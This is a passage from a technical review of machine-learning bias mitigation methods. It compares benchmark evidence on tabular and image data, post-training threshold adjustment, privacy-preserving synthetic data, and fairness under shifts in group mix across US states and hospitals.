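8. **Report one of three conclusions.** The method is better if it passes the corrected test and the gain is large enough to matter. It is equivalent if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Otherwise the study is undecided, and its authors should estimate how many more datasets would settle the question.

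## Evidence from tabular data and from images

Most of the results so far concern images, but researchers designed many bias mitigation methods for tables, such as records of borrowers or defendants. Five benchmarks now cover tables. On test data like the training data, the methods often make decisions more equal between groups but usually reduce accuracy somewhat, much as gap penalties do on images. The clearest difference from images is that, on tables, ordinary training followed by adjusting the decision thresholds often does as well as far more complicated methods.

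### Seventeen methods on eight tasks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, compared 17 methods, some of them versions of the same algorithm. They used five well-known datasets and considered one sensitive attribute at a time, which gave eight tasks, such as predicting income on the Adult dataset with people grouped by sex. For each task they trained logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest and four small neural networks. They ran each of the 938 combinations of method, task and model 50 times.

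| Fairness measure | Combinations with a significant improvement |
|---|---|
| Gap in positive predictions (demographic parity) | 59% |
| Gap in true positive rates | 52% |
| Average of the gaps in true and false positive rates | 50% |
| Accuracy gap | 24% |

The average is 46%. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the combinations, and performance fell in 53% when averaged over 11 measures.

The figure for the accuracy gap is low because a method that pushes a model towards the same answer for everyone can improve the other three measures and worsen this one. In the Adult dataset, 31% of men and 11% of women have a high income. A model that predicted a low income for everyone would have no gap between men and women in positive predictions, true positive rates or false positive rates. But it would be right for 69% of men and 89% of women, an accuracy gap of 20 points.

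Because that kind of improvement is so easy to get, Chen and colleagues also compared each method with a crude alternative. They replaced a random 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the plain model's predictions with the most common outcome. A useful method should lose less performance than this for the same gain in fairness. Reweighting did best, either beating the crude alternative or improving both fairness and performance in 77% of its runs. Both fairness and performance got worse in 25% of runs across all methods, and in 68% of runs for one version of calibrated equalised odds. These figures leave out the accuracy gap, for which the crude alternative doesn't work.

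Some of the failures come from judging a method by a measure it doesn't target. Reject option classification changes uncertain decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group. When Chen and colleagues set it to reduce the gap in positive predictions, 1.3% of runs worsened both that gap and accuracy, while 22.6% worsened both accuracy and the average gap in true and false positive rates.

The neural networks behaved much like logistic regression, so using deep learning doesn't seem to change the result on tabular data. But these networks had only 80 to 124 hidden units each, so they are weak evidence about large image networks. The percentages also cover only five datasets.

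### Thresholds set after training

A plain model and a constrained one are hard to compare when one is more accurate and the other is fairer. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) presents a way to compare them. Group-specific thresholds performed best, a method proposed in a 2016 paper that Hardt co-wrote.

1. They trained 1,000 models, using 20 combinations of model type and fairness method (including none) with 50 random settings each.
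2. For every model, they kept the scores and chose new thresholds for each group to maximise accuracy, with no regard to fairness. They call this "unprocessing", because it undoes the effect of a fairness constraint on the decisions.
3. They picked the single model with the highest accuracy after step 2.
4. They chose thresholds for that model again, this time to maximise accuracy while keeping the equalised-odds gap below a limit. They repeated this for a range of limits.
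5. They compared the results with all 1,000 original models on test data.

Suppose a plain model has 82% accuracy and a 20-point gap, while a constrained model has 79% accuracy and a 5-point gap. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy to 80%, then the fairness constraint accounts for only one of the three points of accuracy between them, and less informative scores account for the other two. We could then expect thresholds on the plain model's better scores to reach a 5-point gap at about 81% accuracy.

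The experimental results fit this reasoning. Across 11 evaluations on six datasets, with 11,000 models, applying thresholds to the most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of fairness, within the 95% confidence intervals. It also took much less computation. Exponentiated gradient, which builds a fair classifier by solving a series of reweighted training problems, took about ten times as long as training the plain model.

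The likely reason is that the plain scores were already nearly as good as the data allow. If a score equals the true probability of the outcome for people with the same inputs, retraining can't make it more informative, and only the threshold is left to choose. Hardt, Price and Srebro proved a version of this in 2016, showing that if the scores are close to the true probabilities, the best thresholds give decisions close to the best possible under equalised odds. Counterexamples exist for some error measures, but they didn't seem to arise on these datasets. The winning models all used gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees and works very well on tabular data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images.

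This is good evidence for thresholds and weaker evidence for plain training. Thresholds are themselves a mitigation method, and the models needed them. On a census income task, the most accurate model had an equalised-odds gap of 38 points across four racial groups, and 16 points when Cruz and Hardt kept only the two largest. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt argue that the method must have helped by making the scores more accurate, since its constraint no longer applied after unprocessing. That seems right, but a practitioner who tried only plain training might still have missed the best scores.

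Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) tested the same threshold method and nine others in *ABCFair*. On a census task about public health insurance, they required that no group defined by sex, age or race have a rate of positive decisions more than 10% above or below the overall rate. The threshold method met this limit with 77.5% accuracy, compared with 78.8% for the unrestricted plain model. Exponentiated gradient was the only other method to meet it, with 49.6% accuracy. With a limit of 30%, again only these two methods qualified, the threshold method with 78.3% accuracy and exponentiated gradient with 72.3%.

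The methods ranked completely differently when Defrance and colleagues judged them by their scores instead of their yes-or-no decisions. A bank might want scores if a loan officer makes the final decision. The threshold method outputs only yes or no, which discards most of the information about how cases rank, and its AUC was around 69, compared with 81.2 for the plain model. One penalty designed for scores kept an AUC of 81.2 at every limit they tried. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the model's users will see decisions or scores.

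### Tables that protect privacy

Organisations that can't share personal records sometimes release artificial ones with similar statistics. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect such a release, usually by adding noise, which can widen gaps between groups. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, tested whether bias mitigation still works when models are trained on such data. They trained gradient boosting, random forests and logistic regression on differentially private artificial versions of four datasets, with 12 privacy levels and eight mitigation methods, and tested every model on original records.

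| Gap between groups | Average change from plain training on the private data | Pairs in which the gap shrank |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rates | −11.9 points | 72.6% |
| Positive predictions | −8.8 points | 74.4% |
| Accuracy | +2.0 points | 40.0% |

Here too, mitigation made decisions more equal but accuracy slightly less equal. The p-values for the first two rows are below 10⁻¹⁶, but they exaggerate how far the result generalises, because the 20,998 pairs come from only four datasets, one of them simulated.

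Adjusting decisions after training worked best. On a score that combined predictive performance with one of the first two gaps, the better of two such methods beat the best method applied to the data in 72.8% of comparisons, and the best method applied during training in 79.2%. The adjustments could have had an unfair advantage because they used real held-out records, while the other methods used only noisy copies. Angelozzi and Arcolezi repeated the test with private records for the adjustment and reached the same conclusion. They did not test deep networks.

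### The same methods on tables and images

The best bridge between the two kinds of data is FFB, in which Han and colleagues ran the same methods on ten tables and four image tasks, for a total of 45,079 runs. They began by checking how much bias there was to remove. They trained ERM ten times on each dataset with different seeds and different splits of the data. These are some of the gaps in positive predictions, with the standard deviation across runs:

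| Data and task | Groups | Gap under ERM, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, "attractive" | Gender | 52.4 ± 1.3 |
| CelebA, wavy hair | Gender | 33.9 ± 1.4 |
| UTKFace, age | Gender | 25.7 ± 1.9 |
| Adult, income | Gender | 16.7 ± 0.7 |
| German, credit | Gender | 7.4 ± 4.4 |
| KDDCensus, income | Race | 1.4 ± 1.2 |
| US census, change of address | Gender | 0.2 ± 0.2 |

They advise against using six of the ten tabular datasets to study fairness, because the gaps are too small or vary too much from run to run, but they keep all four image tasks. No method can reliably close a very small gap. Three of the eight tasks in the comparison by Chen and colleagues use German or Bank, which are both among the six unsuitable datasets. The 46% from that comparison may therefore understate what mitigation achieves when there is a stable gap to close.

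A dataset can look unbiased only because the groups are broad. On the health insurance task, Defrance and colleagues found that the plain model's average score for each of two broad groups was within 5% of the overall average. When they combined sex, age and race into finer groups, the largest difference from the overall average was 48%.

HSIC had the best overall results in FFB. It led on tables, but its fairness and performance were both worse on images. Ganesh and colleagues later showed that even its lead on tables depended on the training settings. One adversarial method gave scattered results that its strength setting barely controlled. On both tables and images, fairness varied more between training runs than accuracy did.

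On data like the training data, the tabular and image evidence mostly agrees. Fairness penalties make decisions more equal on both, and usually reduce accuracy somewhat, as GapReg did in Tan and colleagues' image benchmark. The tabular benchmarks provide less evidence about whether any group benefits, because their main results combine gaps between groups with overall performance and don't give a score for the worst-off group.

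### Why tables and images can differ

A row in a census table leaves out most of what determines a person's income, so some people with the same entries have different outcomes, and no model can predict them all correctly. On the five census tasks that Cruz and Hardt used, the best accuracy ranged from 71% to 83%, even with more than half a million people in every dataset. Because the model makes errors on its training data, a fairness constraint can compare those errors across groups and correct the differences. A large image network can often fit its training labels almost perfectly, which leaves such a constraint nothing to correct and is one reason these networks tend to level down.

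A network's size and how closely it fits the training data probably matter more here than whether the input is a table or an image. The small networks in the comparison by Chen and colleagues are consistent with this view, because they behaved like logistic regression. A direct test would train networks of increasing size on the same table to find the size at which fairness constraints met in training stop holding for new people.

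Tables also tend to have a column for sex, age or race, which makes group-specific thresholds easy to apply. With a photograph, someone has to supply the group or a second model has to predict it. But deleting the column from a table leaves a similar level of unfairness, according to earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, because other columns contain much of the same information.

How easily a model can detect the group varies a lot within both tabular data and images. In the experiments described earlier, networks revealed sex more clearly on Adult than on Dutch, and more clearly from chest X-rays than from eye photographs. A result that depends on detecting the group could therefore carry over from Adult to chest X-rays but not to eye photographs.

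### Waterbirds and a table with two sets of labels

Whether the test data share the training data's bias may matter more than any of this. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water, so that most waterbirds in the training set appear over water. In the standard test images, the background no longer predicts the species, so a network that ignores it makes fewer mistakes.

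Faces and medical images are different because signs of the group can still help predict the label in the test data. This fits the results of Tan and colleagues, in which most methods beat ERM for the worse-served group on Waterbirds but few did on CelebA. However, training ERM with a better optimiser removed nearly all of the wins on Waterbirds, which weakens the contrast. The much larger gains from DFR and GroupDRO in other studies of Waterbirds are better evidence that these methods can correct for a misleading background.

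*ABCFair* includes a similarly structured dataset of 856 school students. Each student has two labels, one from people who guessed how the student would do and one from the student's actual results. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses, which they assumed to be much more biased. Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but the same models showed the opposite pattern when tested on the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual results.

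The dataset is very small, so the ranking of individual methods could easily change. But one would expect the reversal if the models had learned the guessers' prejudices. The reversal also casts doubt on every benchmark with only one set of labels. If those labels are biased, part of the accuracy that a fairness method seems to lose is agreement with the bias, and losing that agreement does no harm.

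### Census data across US states

Much of the work on tabular data under distribution shift uses the US census data that Ding, Hardt and colleagues released in *Retiring Adult* (2021) to replace the ageing Adult dataset. The data cover every state, so researchers can train a model on one state and test it on another. Ding and colleagues found that accuracy and fairness changed unpredictably from state to state, even for models adjusted to satisfy equalised odds in the state where they were trained.

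Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, study the simplest difference between states, which is the mix of groups. Suppose a model gives positive predictions to a share $r_0$ of one group and $r_1$ of the other. If the second group makes up a share $\pi$ of the population, the overall rate is

$$P(\pi) = r_0 + \pi\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

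In their example, $r_0$ is 80% and $r_1$ is 40%. The overall rate is 68% in a state where the second group is 30% of the population, and 56% in a state where it is 60%. The demographic parity gap is 40 points in both states because each group's rate stays the same. The slope of the line is the gap, so a model with no gap gives the same overall rate in every state.

Fairness measures hold up less well under other differences between states. The second row of this table shows the group-specific prevalence shift that Asiaee and Aryan analysed.

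| What differs in the new state | Demographic parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | Overall rate of positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of groups | Same | Same | Changes, unless the parity gap is zero |
| Only how common the outcome is in each group | Can change | Same | Can change |
| The inputs of people with the same group and outcome | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Taturyan and colleagues trained models to predict income in California and tested them in 11 other states. Two of their baselines, one that applied a fairness constraint during training and one that adjusted the decisions afterwards, had a lower rate of positive predictions in states with a higher share of White residents. The rate fell below the target where that share was highest. Their method combines 30 logistic regressions, each trained for a different mix of groups, and adds a constraint that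 holds the overall rate near the target. Its rate stayed closest to the target in all 11 states but still varied somewhat, because the states differ in more than their racial mix.

Staying near a target is a different aim from closing a gap between groups, and it isn't always desirable. The target came from California, and if people in another state really earn less, a model that predicts high incomes at California's rate will make more mistakes there. On familiar data from Adult, the method lost more accuracy than its rivals when the researchers required a small parity gap. When they aimed for equal true positive rates instead, all the methods were within half a percentage point of one another in accuracy, and the differences in fairness were no larger than the variation between random seeds. These models were logistic regressions, so the results may not hold for deep networks.

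Adjusting decision thresholds has the strongest record on tabular data from the training distribution, but the adjusted decisions can become less fair on data from a different distribution. Schrouff and colleagues found this when they moved an intensive care model from a hospital's general units to its cardiac units. Results across states and hospital units were mixed, as they were for chest X-rays, where fairness in Boston did not reliably predict fairness elsewhere.

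### When a fairness method only corrects the mix of groups

A change in the mix of groups can also make a fairness method look better than it is. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) considers a health model trained where a minority makes up 10% of patients and used where it makes up 30%. The patients within each group are the same in both places. Plain training fits the model to the original mix, so it gives the minority too little weight for the new place.

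The two pneumonia models from the start of this report show the effect. One is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, and the other is wrong for 7% and 15%.

| Share of older patients | Average error of the first model | Average error of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, at the training hospital | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| 30%, at the new hospital | 12.5% | 9.4% |

ERM picks the first model. A fairness method that favours older patients picks the second, which is 3.1 points more accurate at the new hospital. Ordinary training weighted to match the new hospital's patient mix would also have picked the second model, without a fairness constraint, so the gain does not show that fairness improves accuracy. Asiaee and Aryan therefore want researchers to correct the weights of the plain baseline first and then compare fairness methods against it.

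The best correction is usually a partial one. Weighting a small group heavily makes the model depend more on a few people, who may be unrepresentative. If $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of minority and majority cases and $\lambda$ is the weight on the minority, this uncertainty grows with

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{n_0}$$

With 100 older and 900 younger patients, the sum is 0.00100 at a weight of 10%, 0.00125 at 25% and 0.00144 at 30%. Moving all the way to the new mix raises the uncertainty by 44%, and stopping at 25% raises it by 25%. Asiaee and Aryan prove that the weight that minimises their bound on the total error lies between the two mixes:

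$$\lambda^* = (1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\text{new}} + \gamma\,\pi_{\text{train}}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{new}}$ and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ are the minority's shares in the new place and in the training data. A researcher can choose the fraction $\gamma$ by cross-validation. It is larger when the minority sample is small or the groups need similar models, and it shrinks towards zero as the data grow, so a very large dataset justifies the full correction.

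In the paper's experiments on Adult and COMPAS, the partial correction did as well as the alternatives or better, and the apparent gains in accuracy from fairness methods disappeared. The proof assumes a smooth, strongly convex objective, such as that of regularised logistic regression, so it does not cover deep networks. The paper also cites evidence that highly uneven weights can make deep networks worse. The corrected baseline would need separate testing on images before anyone relied on it there.
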